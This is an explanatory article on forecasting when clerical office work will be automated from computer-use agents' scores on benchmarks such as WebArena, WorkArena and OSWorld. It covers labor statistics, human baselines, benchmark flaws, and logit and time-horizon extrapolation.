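# Using AI agents' benchmark scores to forecast when office work will be automated

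## What is being forecast, and the reasoning from scores to dates

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating websites and software over many steps. It opens a page, reads it, fills in a form and goes on to the next page, much as an office worker would. A web agent is a computer-use agent that works in a browser. Researchers test these systems on fixed sets of web and desktop tasks, give the same tasks to people, and compare the success rates. The agents scored far below people at first, but in 2025 and 2026 they passed the human score on some of the tests.

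Many of the test tasks resemble clerks' daily work, so one could forecast when office work will be automated by measuring how fast the gap is closing and extending the trend to the year it closes. A test score is a percentage on a list of tasks, so using it to forecast what will happen to jobs and employers requires several premises, each of which could be wrong.

### Clerical work in the official statistics

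The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies most clerical occupations as office and administrative support. Workers in this group prepare and organize documents, track products and provide information to the public. The bureau's survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), found that they held 17.75 million of the country's 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025. That is 11.4% of employment, the largest share of any major group in the bureau's *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). *Employment Level* (2026), a household survey series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED, puts the group at 16.38 million people in February 2026. The first survey counts jobs on employers' payrolls and the second counts people, so the lower second figure is not evidence that employment fell.

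The group includes 3.3 million secretaries and administrative assistants, 2.6 million customer service representatives, and 1.4 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, but also 328,820 mail carriers, whom browser software will not replace. Data entry keyers, whose work is perhaps closest to what the agents do in tests, held 127,080 jobs, less than 1% of the group. A forecast that applies a benchmark result to all 17.75 million jobs therefore starts from too large a number.

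Outside the United States, the usual category is "clerical support workers", group 4 of the International Standard Classification of Occupations. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency, maintains the classification. The Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Major Group 4 Clerical Support Workers* reproduces the definition, which covers people who record, organize, store, compute and retrieve information, and who handle money, travel arrangements, requests for information and appointments. The listed tasks include typing, entering data into computers, and keeping records of stocks and transport.

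The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *General Office Clerks* profile describes a single job in more detail. These clerks answer telephones and emails, schedule appointments, type and edit routine memos, file and update records, prepare and process bills, and enter data. They also sort incoming mail, receive visitors and run the photocopier. Their duties often change from day to day with the employer's needs, and they also vary by workplace. A clerk at a university may process applications, while one at a hospital files and retrieves medical records.

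Online administrative work is the part of office work that a person can do entirely on a computer, such as data entry, scheduling, invoicing, record-keeping and routine correspondence. It is not an official category, and it is spread across occupations. A data entry keyer may do little else, while a receptionist does some of it between visitors.

### How a computer-use agent works

An agent works in a loop. It receives a description of the screen, chooses an action, and then receives a description of the result. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop in detail for a web agent. Its test is built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT support, human resources and customer service. Agents take the test through BrowserGym, a browser environment released by the same team.

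At each step, BrowserGym supplies the conversation with the user, the addresses of the open pages, and any error message from the last action. It also supplies the current page as HTML, as a screenshot, and as an accessibility tree, which is a structured outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels. The agent's designer chooses which of these to give to a language model, which then produces an action such as clicking a numbered button, entering text in a numbered field, or running a few lines of Python code. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the process repeats.

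Each observation covers only the current view, so an agent that needs a figure from three pages back must have some memory of its own. Even after basic cleaning, the HTML of a ServiceNow page is 40,000 to 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The forms also change as the agent fills them in. Setting an incident to "Resolved", for example, makes the resolution notes compulsory.

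Drouin and colleagues give the example of an IT support employee who sets up accounts for new hires. The employee checks a dashboard, opens the list of requests from a menu, filters it, sorts it by priority, creates a user profile for each new hire and orders a laptop. WorkArena contains all of these operations, but as separate tasks, whereas the employee has to do them in sequence and notice if one has gone wrong.

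### Fixed benchmarks and human baselines

A fixed benchmark is a set of test tasks, starting conditions and scoring rules meant to stay the same for every system. WorkArena turns 33 tasks into 19,912 instances by filling templates with different names and values. Each instance has a written goal that contains all the information an agent needs.

A program then checks the result. If the task was to create a record, the program looks for the new entry in the database and compares its values with the correct ones. If the task was to find a fact in the company's help articles, the program accepts several phrasings of the answer, such as "85%" and "8.5 out of 10". Each task also comes with a scripted solution, which proves that the task is possible. If a script stops working after ServiceNow updates its software, the makers know which task to repair.

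The agent's success rate is the share of tasks that pass the check. A human baseline is the success rate of testers whom researchers recruit to pursue the same goals on the same websites, with the same checks. It depends on who the testers are, how well they know the software and how hard they try, so it describes that group under those conditions, not people in general.

The gap is the human baseline minus the agent's success rate, in percentage points. WebArena is an earlier benchmark that uses realistic shopping, forum, software-development and content-management sites. Drouin and colleagues cite WebArena success rates of 14% for an agent built on the language model GPT-4 and 78% for people, a gap of 64 points. Their own GPT-4 agent, which had more information about each page and a wider choice of actions, scored 25.4%. That improvement seems to come at least partly from changes to the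 software around the model, so the gap depends on the whole system, not just the model.

### Three dates for one job

"Automation" can refer to three events. The first is technical feasibility, when an agent can do a task well enough. The second is adoption, when employers use the agent for that task. The third is job loss, when fewer people are employed. A forecast that does not specify which one it means is hard to check, because it can be right about one and wrong by a decade about another.

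*Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, distinguishes between predicting what AI systems can do, what people use them for, and how workflows and employment change. Lee writes that "capability does not imply adoption". Use also depends on cost, a firm's data and rules, what managers believe, and whether workers accept the tool.

Official measures of "exposure" to AI rate occupations by what AI could do or is already used for, and do not forecast job loss. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) summarizes the ILO's 2025 index, which ranks occupations by how far AI could automate their tasks. About 25% of workers worldwide are in jobs with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest category. Clerical and digital roles are the most exposed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure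 categories*, from August 2026, combine two rankings of each occupation, one based on what AI could in theory help with and the other on what people have been using the AI models Claude and Copilot to do. The bureau warns that its categories do not estimate the probability of adoption, the number of workers replaced, or the growth or decline of employment.

General office clerks show how far apart the three dates can be. The United States had 2.6 million such jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 156,200 fewer by 2035, a fall of 6%. It partly attributes the fall to automated phone systems, electronic filing and file-sharing software, which let other office workers do what clerks used to do for them. Offices have had such products for decades, so automating these tasks has long been technically feasible, and adoption is well advanced. Yet the bureau expects the job losses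 to continue for another ten years. It also projects about 249,000 openings a year over the same decade, because people retire or change occupation. An employer can therefore reduce the number of clerks by not replacing those who leave, which is slower and much less visible than layoffs.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose that in 2027 an agent becomes able to prepare a hospital's bills to an acceptable standard. The hospital might not use it until 2030, when its contract for billing software ends. The billing clerk would then spend more time on phone calls and patients' records, and the hospital might not close the post until 2034, when the clerk retires. The years are invented, but the sequence is not unusual.

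The three events don't have to happen in that order. Jobs can disappear from an occupation before any computer-use agent can do all of its work. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported from the bureau's analysis that a mix of AI, mobile data capture and optical character recognition (software that converts images of text into editable text) is already replacing data entry work.

### The inference in six premises

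The simplest forecast from a benchmark assumes that the gap between the agents' score and the human baseline shrinks at a constant rate. If the gap is *G* percentage points today and shrinks by *r* points a year, the agents will match the baseline in *G*/*r* years. For example, a 64-point gap that shrinks by 16 points a year would close in four years.

That calculation predicts only when agents will reach the human score on that benchmark. A forecaster who treats the result as the date when employers will hand clerical work over to agents has to accept six premises.

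1. **The gap measures a real difference in ability.** The agents and the people must have faced the same tasks under comparable conditions, and the checks must accept good work and reject bad work. If this premise fails, the forecast has the wrong starting point. Checks that reject correct answers from agents make the gap too wide, so the forecast date is too late. If an agent has already seen the answers in its training data, or if the human testers were careless, the gap is too narrow and the date is too early.

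2. **The trend can be extended.** The forecast assumes that the gap will go on closing as it has so far. Faster progress would bring the date forward and slower progress would push it back. If progress stopped short of the human score, there would be no date at all. The further ahead the predicted crossing lies, the more an error in the rate matters.

3. **The tested tasks resemble the job.** What matters here is the task mix, the shares of different kinds of task in a benchmark or a job. If a clerk spends half the week on telephone calls and unclear requests that the benchmark leaves out, the forecast can date only the automation of the other half. The mismatch can also run the other way. A job made up mostly of the benchmark's easier tasks could become automatable years before the average score suggests.

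4. **The success rate is high enough for the work.** Matching a group of testers does not make an agent fit for use. Employers also need reliability, meaning that the agent succeeds consistently when the same or similar work comes round again and that its failures are predictable. Where a mistake is expensive and hard to notice, as with a payment to the wrong supplier, the required rate may be well above the human baseline, and the date moves back. Where mistakes are cheap and easy to see, an agent may be useful before it matches people.

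5. **The agent costs less than the worker.** The relevant figure is the cost per accepted result: everything an employer spends to obtain one usable result, including running the agent, checking its work and repairing its failures. The median general office clerk in the United States earned $21.64 an hour in May 2025, so six minutes of a clerk's time costs about $2.16 in wages. An agent that costs more than that for a six-minute task has no price advantage over the clerk, even with a perfect score. Failure here leaves the date of technical feasibility alone and delays adoption until the agent's costs fall or wages rise.

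6. **Employers then adopt it.** A capable and cheap agent still has to find its way into existing software, contracts and routines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* factsheet explains that the bureau assumes technology will progress at its historical pace. The bureau considers this a generally sound assumption, in part because employers and workers can take time to work out how to use something new, though it accepts that AI may bring faster change. If employers are slow, years may pass between a correct forecast of capability and any visible change in offices. If they buy agents early, in the expectation that the products will improve, adoption can begin before premises 4 and 5 hold.

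The first four premises concern technical feasibility and the last two concern adoption. None of them covers job loss, which also depends on whether employers respond to the time saved by cutting posts or by giving the same clerks other work.

The premises also affect the final date in different ways. In the simple case where employers wait until agents are both good enough and cheap enough, adoption begins at the later of those two dates, plus the time employers take to act. If agents become good enough in 2027 but remain too expensive until 2030, a one-year error in the 2027 date doesn't change the forecast, but a one-year error in the 2030 date or in the employers' delay moves it by a year. A forecaster can therefore measure the benchmark trend precisely and still miss the date of adoption by years.

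## What a gap between agents and people measures

A forecast based on the gap between agents and people depends on the reliability of both scores. To judge whether the gap measures a real difference in ability, a forecaster needs to know what the tasks were, how a program checked the results, and which people set the human baseline. WebArena, WorkArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld differ in all three respects.

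### WebArena

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a software-development platform and the back office of an online store. They chose these after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Much of the content comes from real sites, and the shop has about 90,000 products. Because the copies run on the testers' own machines, every agent can start from the same state, and no outside company can redesign a page between tests.

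The benchmark has 812 tasks. In one, the agent has to find the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number. The scoring program accepts any reply that contains the correct name and email address. When the agent has to change something, such as publishing a forum post, a program inspects the page or the site's database afterwards. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent passes by reporting that they can't be done.

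Five computer science graduate students set the human baseline. They attempted one task from each of 170 templates, took 110 seconds per task on average, and completed 78.24%. About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a travel distance when asked for a travel time, or a customer's name without the email address. In the other half, they did something that didn't serve the request at all. A clerk who looks up customers all day would probably make fewer of the slips. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people with other backgrounds might score differently. Many tasks require specialist knowledge, such as what a "merge request" is in software development.

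The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, 64 points below the students' score. The two scores are not quite comparable, however, because the students' instructions included what to answer if a task was impossible, and the agent's prompt did not. With the same instruction, GPT-4 wrongly labeled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible and scored only 11.70%. Deleting that one sentence from the prompt raised the score to 14.41%.

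### WorkArena

WorkArena, the ServiceNow benchmark, is closer to clerical work. In a typical task, the agent creates a database record by filling in a form with up to 26 fields, some hidden behind tabs. Drouin and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the tasks. It placed 77.8% of the catalog orders correctly but failed every task that involved filtering a list, because it couldn't operate ServiceNow's unusual filter menu.

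WorkArena has no human baseline, so nobody can say how large the gap between agents and people is on its tasks. Its scripted solutions don't show how often a person would succeed.

Boisvert and colleagues (2024) tested people on *WorkArena++*, a harder follow-up to *WorkArena* on the same platform, ServiceNow. Most of the 15 volunteers had little or no experience with the software. They watched a 15-minute video and explored the software for another 15 minutes. They then completed 93.9% of 98 tasks, while GPT-4o completed 2.1%.

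### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved the test from the browser to the whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, mostly with free programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent about 1,800 hours collecting tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to videos and writing the checks that grade them.

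Many tasks begin in the middle of someone's work, with a file already open. In one example given by Epoch AI, a research organization that later reviewed the benchmark, the agent has to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. When the agent stops, a program scores only the final state of the machine, in this case the contents of the spreadsheet.

The human testers were again computer science students, who had basic computer skills but had not used these programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%). Their median time per task was 112 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. The best agent, again based on GPT-4, completed 12.24%, a gap of about 60 percentage points.

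Xie and colleagues did not analyze why the students failed. Epoch AI assumes that unclear instructions, faulty tasks and a lack of motivation all contributed. The cause matters for a forecast. If the students failed because the checks were wrong, the true human score is higher than 72%. If they failed because GIMP was new to them, the score is right for beginners but too low for people who use it at work.

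### How the scores rose

On the original WebArena, Drouin and colleagues' GPT-4o agent scored 23.5% in 2024. ServiceNow has since released a corrected version, WebArena-Verified. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it keeps the original setting, with audited tasks and reference answers and checks that always give the same verdict on the same result. OpenAI reported a score of 67.3% on this version in *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026). The 11-point difference between that score and the students' 78.24% mixes two tests, because the students worked on the original tasks under the original checks.

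The same flaw affects the most widely quoted result from OSWorld. In July 2025, XLANG Lab replaced the benchmark with OSWorld-Verified. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or had started to block automated visitors, and some checks had rejected valid work. One task asked the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which could reasonably be read as including or excluding the empty line between them. The best agent at the time scored 60.76%. XLANG Lab kept the human score of about 72% from the original study and did not test people on the repaired tasks.

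Agents passed the students' baseline of 72.36% in December 2025, when Simular (2025), a company that develops computer-use agents, announced a score of 72.6% for its Agent S. The difference is smaller than one task. Simular's method also runs several attempts at each task and selects the best one, an advantage the students don't seem to have had. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists ten attempts per task for the record score. With a single attempt per task and Claude Opus 4.5 as the only model, Agent S averaged 66.0%.

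The lead soon became too large for such details to explain. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) collected figures from the developers' documents: 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. By August, Claude Fable 5 had an official score of 86.0%, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also run code had 90.2%. By then, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page had announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on it in September.

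| Benchmark | Date | Agent or model | Agent's score | Human baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.41% | 78.24% | Zhou and colleagues |
| WebArena | 2024 | GPT-4o | 23.5% | 78.24% | Drouin and colleagues |
| WebArena-Verified | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | None on this version | OpenAI |
| WorkArena | 2024 | GPT-4o | 42.7% | None | Drouin and colleagues |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | 72.36% | Xie and colleagues |
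| OSWorld-Verified | Mid-2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | About 72%, from the original OSWorld | XLANG Lab |
| OSWorld-Verified | December 2025 | Agent S | 72.6% | As above | Simular |
| OSWorld-Verified | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | As above | OpenAI |
| OSWorld-Verified | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | As above | Yutori |

Some of the rise comes from better test conditions rather than better models. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, then 74.0% for the same model with a new setting that preserved the full resolution of the screenshots. Agents in the original study also had to stop after 15 steps, while most of the recent top-scoring agents were allowed up to 100. On the official leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. About 20 points of the difference between its best score and the 12.24% of 2024 therefore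 came from letting the agent work for longer. The higher score is still the relevant one for forecasting what agents can do, since an employer has no reason to stop an agent after 15 steps. But developers can raise the step limit or sharpen the screenshots only so far, so these gains may not continue.

### Epoch AI's audit of OSWorld

Epoch AI examined the benchmark's tasks when the best scores were almost 70%. One reviewer classified each of the 361 tasks in regular use (most testers leave out eight that depend on Google Drive), and a colleague checked a random sample. They found most tasks realistic but simple. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only about 12% take more than 20.

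The benchmark has also changed over time. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 update changed most of the task instructions, and the makers later changed about another 10%. But XLANG Lab says the team mainly repaired the checks and reworded tasks only when it had to. Either way, a repair that makes an impossible task possible raises agents' scores even if the agents haven't improved.

About 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. These errors can lower or raise a score. In one task, the agent has to show rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, and the check fails any search that isn't set to noon, even though the instruction doesn't specify a time. In another, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and wants to zoom out a little. The check accepts any reduction, so an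 agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% also passes.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. For example, the program that checks a hotel search on TripAdvisor looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. WebArena avoids this problem by using private copies of websites, but it never tests an agent on the web as it is today.

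Live websites also make it hard to compare results over time, but they are where people work. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They concluded that published scores had overstated the progress of web agents, partly because earlier tests relied on easy tasks and on automatic judges that often disagreed with people. The best agent they tested, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks. A year later, OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. The websites will have changed between the two tests, and the scoring may have too, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a result from early 2025 is no longer a good reason to think that agents fail on live sites. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so the 92.8% can't be used to measure the gap between agents and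 people.

### When an agent writes a script

Epoch AI's audit also showed that much of OSWorld requires little pointing and clicking. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks in a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30% or so, it can replace much of the clicking with a short program. The spreadsheet with the blank cells is one of these. A clerk would select cells and copy values, but an agent can fill the whole block at once with a few lines of Python. The check compares only the finished spreadsheet, so both pass. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software for editing spreadsheets in a test where its developers had given it no special tool for running code.

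If the employer wants a completed spreadsheet, using a script to fill it in should count as doing the clerk's task, just as a bookkeeper's work counts when she uses a formula. The script is also faster and less likely to skip a row.

The score can mislead a forecaster who applies it to software that an agent can't script. Clerks can use many office systems only through a web page, and an employer may have good reasons to forbid an agent from running its own code there. Suppose an agent completes all of the 45% of tasks that it can do largely by script, but only half of the other 55%, which depend on clicking. It would score 72.5%, just above the human baseline. Real agents' results don't divide so neatly, and some of the current leaders score above 80% without a separate channel for code. But two agents with the same score could differ greatly in how useful they are to a hospital whose billing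 system runs only in a browser.

### Who sets the baseline

The students who took the OSWorld test had never used the programs before. Comparing agents with them is reasonable if the question is whether an agent can deal with unfamiliar software. Clerks, however, use the same few programs every day, and an experienced clerk is valuable partly because they don't have to search for the right menu.

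Even two groups of students can produce different baselines. Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own testers, who completed 88%, ten points more than the graduate students in the original study. The choice of tasks could explain part of the difference, and so could chance, because the samples are small. If the gap between agents and people shrinks by 16 points a year, raising the human baseline by ten points delays the forecast date by about seven months.

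The repairs to OSWorld create a similar uncertainty. Suppose that a tenth of the original tasks were impossible and that the makers have since fixed all of them. The students would then have completed 267 of about 332 sound tasks, or 80%, and people with the same ability would score about the same on the repaired version. The one-tenth figure is invented, but the example shows that the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified could plausibly be several points higher than the one that agents passed in December 2025.

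### Equal scores and different failures

An agent and a group of people can have the same success rate without succeeding at the same tasks. If each fails 28% of a benchmark's tasks, the gap between them is zero, whether or not their failures overlap. If they fail exactly the same tasks, the tasks themselves are probably flawed. If they have no failures in common, then on 56% of the tasks one succeeds where the other fails.

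In the original OSWorld results, two agents had almost identical overall scores. One used GPT-4, read only a text outline of the screen, and scored 12.24%. The other used GPT-4V, which can process images, also received screenshots, and scored 12.17%. On tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations, the agent with screenshots scored 6.99%, nearly twice the text-only agent's 3.58%, but it did worse than that agent with the code editor and the image editor. The students scored between 70% and 75% in every category. The GPT-4 agent trailed them by 60 points overall, which understated its 68-point gap on office tasks.

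The kind of mistake also matters to an employer, but a success rate counts every failed task the same. On WebArena, some of the students left out half of an answer. In one case, GPT-4 kept typing the same search until it ran out of steps. In another, asked which product had sold best in 2022, it took its answer from a list of recent purchases on the home page instead of generating the sales report. A supervisor would quickly notice the unfinished search, but the wrong product could easily end up in a presentation.

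### What "human level" means here

On OSWorld-Verified, an agent reaches "human level" by completing at least 72% of a set of mostly short computer tasks. Students new to the software completed that share on an earlier version of the test. Agents have clearly reached this level. Higher step limits, sharper screenshots and repaired tasks explain some of the rise in agents' scores from 12% to 86%, but probably not most of it.

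The exact human baseline also doesn't much change the date when agents passed it. If the baseline were 80%, agents would have passed it in April 2026, when a model called Holo3 reached 80.4% on the official leaderboard. If it were 90%, they would have passed it in July. Scores rose so fast that an 18-point disagreement about how well people do moves the date by only seven months.

None of these studies tested experienced office workers, so "human level" does not mean that agents match them. To compare the two, researchers would have to recruit clerks, let them use the software they know, and give clerks and agents the same version of the tasks and the same number of attempts. OSWorld-Verified is probably no longer suitable for this comparison. If around a tenth of its tasks are still faulty, a skilled clerk might also score about 90%, and the test could not show whether the clerk or the agent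 was better.

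## Extending the trend in scores

Even with sound scores, a forecaster has to decide how to extend them into the future. On OSWorld, a straight line through the 2024 scores would have predicted much slower progress than occurred. The best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% around the end of that year, according to Epoch AI, a gain of about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, agents would have matched the students' 72.36% in the summer of 2027, but they matched it in December 2025.

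### Why percentages follow an S-curve

Agents' scores on a benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, tracing a stretched S over time, because tasks differ in difficulty and a success rate can't exceed 100%. When agents are weak, most tasks are far beyond them, so an improvement adds only a few successes. Later, many tasks are just beyond them, and the same improvement adds many more. Near the top, progress slows because the only tasks left are the hardest ones and those whose checks reject correct work.

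Odds make this pattern easier to extend. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks succeeds four times for every failure, so its odds are 4 to 1. Odds have no upper limit. If an agent starts at 12% and its odds rise by a factor of 1.82 in each period, its scores will be 12%, 20%, 31%, 45%, 60%, 73%, 83%, 90% and 94%. Although the odds improve at a constant rate, the gain in score per period grows from 8 points to 15 and then shrinks to 4.

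Extending a straight line through these scores gives forecasts that are too late at the start and too early near the top. A forecaster who used the first two scores would expect a gain of 8 points per period and predict that the score would reach 73% in almost seven more periods, but it takes four. Someone who measured the trend in the middle, at 15 points per period, would expect the score to rise from 60% to 90% in two periods, but it takes three.

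On OSWorld, extending the odds would have worked better than extending the percentages, though still not well. Based on the same two scores from 2024, the odds method predicts 54% for the end of 2025 and a straight line through the percentages predicts 43%. The actual result was 72.6%. The higher step limits and repaired tasks may explain some of the remaining error.

### The time horizon

A percentage also ties the forecast to one test. Once agents complete nearly everything on OSWorld, its scores can't measure further improvement. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is how long the task takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

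METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The formula for the curve is

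logit(*p*) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t*. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The expression in brackets uses logarithms to base 2, so it is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by *e* to the power *β*.

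If a task is as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. On METR's own tasks, *β* averages roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by 1.82. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

The formula also explains the S-curve. Each time an agent's horizon doubles, its odds of success on a task of any given length rise by a factor of 1.82, which produces the scores from 12% to 94% above. The score levels off as it approaches 100%, but the horizon can keep doubling.

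The formula can't show whether the trend will hold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data on 228 tasks. They point out that METR doesn't use the models' release dates to fit the time horizons, so it observed their steady doubling rather than assumed it. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, and progress since 2024 has probably been faster.

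### What a horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of a clerk's work. The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them with new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who knows the work. The tasks are also much tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

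For clerical work, the horizon can also understate what an agent could do. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same reasoning, entering 500 unrelated invoices is a five-minute task done 500 times, even though it may take a clerk a week. An agent with a short horizon could do it if it made few enough mistakes.

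The scale has no upper limit, but METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, its estimated horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%.

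The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend up or down without changing the doubling time. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the doubling time.

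In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks, and some that require judgment, to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons are still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. The models did worse where success is harder to define. METR's staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. A program also can't check how well a clerk handles unclear requests, though that work is very different from designing research.

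### Computer use compared with other domains

METR's main trend comes from software and research tasks, so it can't be applied directly to office work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, in fields from math contests to self-driving cars.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score for each agent, and one number can't determine both *h* and *β*. For these benchmarks, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6, as on its own tasks. It then found the *h* at which the predicted success rate, averaged over the benchmark's task lengths, equaled the agent's actual score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

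In software, math and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, so computer use seemed to be about two years behind rather than stuck. Self-driving horizons grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR saw no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

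Poor aim with the mouse may explain part of the lag. Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failed OSWorld attempts, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR doubted that this could explain the lag on WebArena, where agents can select page elements from a text description.

METR attached several warnings to these results, and some of them apply especially to computer use:

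- It had no results for individual OSWorld tasks, so it could not check whether longer tasks were harder for agents there, let alone whether *β* was 0.6. On a programming benchmark where the true slope was much steeper, the shortcut made horizons appear to grow too fast.
- The shortcut can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.
- OSWorld's task lengths came from recorded demonstrations. METR divided them by 0.7236, the students' success rate, to allow for tasks that people failed.
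- Public leaderboards mix agents with different designs and computing budgets.
- Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar ones. METR therefore expects real work to be harder.

The last warning has some support from inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark results with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. Although the comparison covers research, forecasters should expect some difference of the same kind for clerical work.

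OSWorld's later scores can be used to check whether the growth METR found has continued. Between April 2024 and June 2026, the score rose from 12.24% to 83.5%, reached by Claude Opus 4.8. This is an increase of 3.59 in the logit. If *β* is 0.6, the horizon doubled six times in those 26 months, or about once every four months. This fits METR's finding of similar growth rates, but it depends on the assumed slope. The same scores imply a doubling every two months if *β* is 0.3, and every seven months if *β* is 1. Longer step limits and repaired tasks also contributed to the rise, so the models' horizons probably grew somewhat more slowly.

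### A test on tasks 48 times longer

If the formula holds for office work, a score on short tasks should predict the score on long ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) allows a rough test, because Claude Opus 4.8 has scores on both versions. The median task takes people about two minutes in the first OSWorld and about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long, in its successor, where the tasks are whole workflows.

1. On the short tasks, the model scored 83.5%. Its odds were 0.835/0.165, or 5.06 to 1, so its logit was 1.62.
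2. A factor of 48 is 5.58 doublings.
3. With *β* at 0.6, those doublings lower the logit by 3.35, to −1.73.
4. A logit of −1.73 corresponds to odds of 0.18 to 1, or a success rate of 15%.

On the long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 actually had a full completion rate of 20.6%. (Full completion means that a task passes every check.) The prediction was about six points too low, which is close for such a large jump in length. Other slopes do much worse:

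| Slope *β* | Horizon implied by 83.5% on two-minute tasks | Predicted success on 96-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 minutes | 49% |
| 0.6 | 13 minutes | 15% |
| 1.0 | 6 minutes | 2% |
| Measured on OSWorld 2.0 | | 20.6% |

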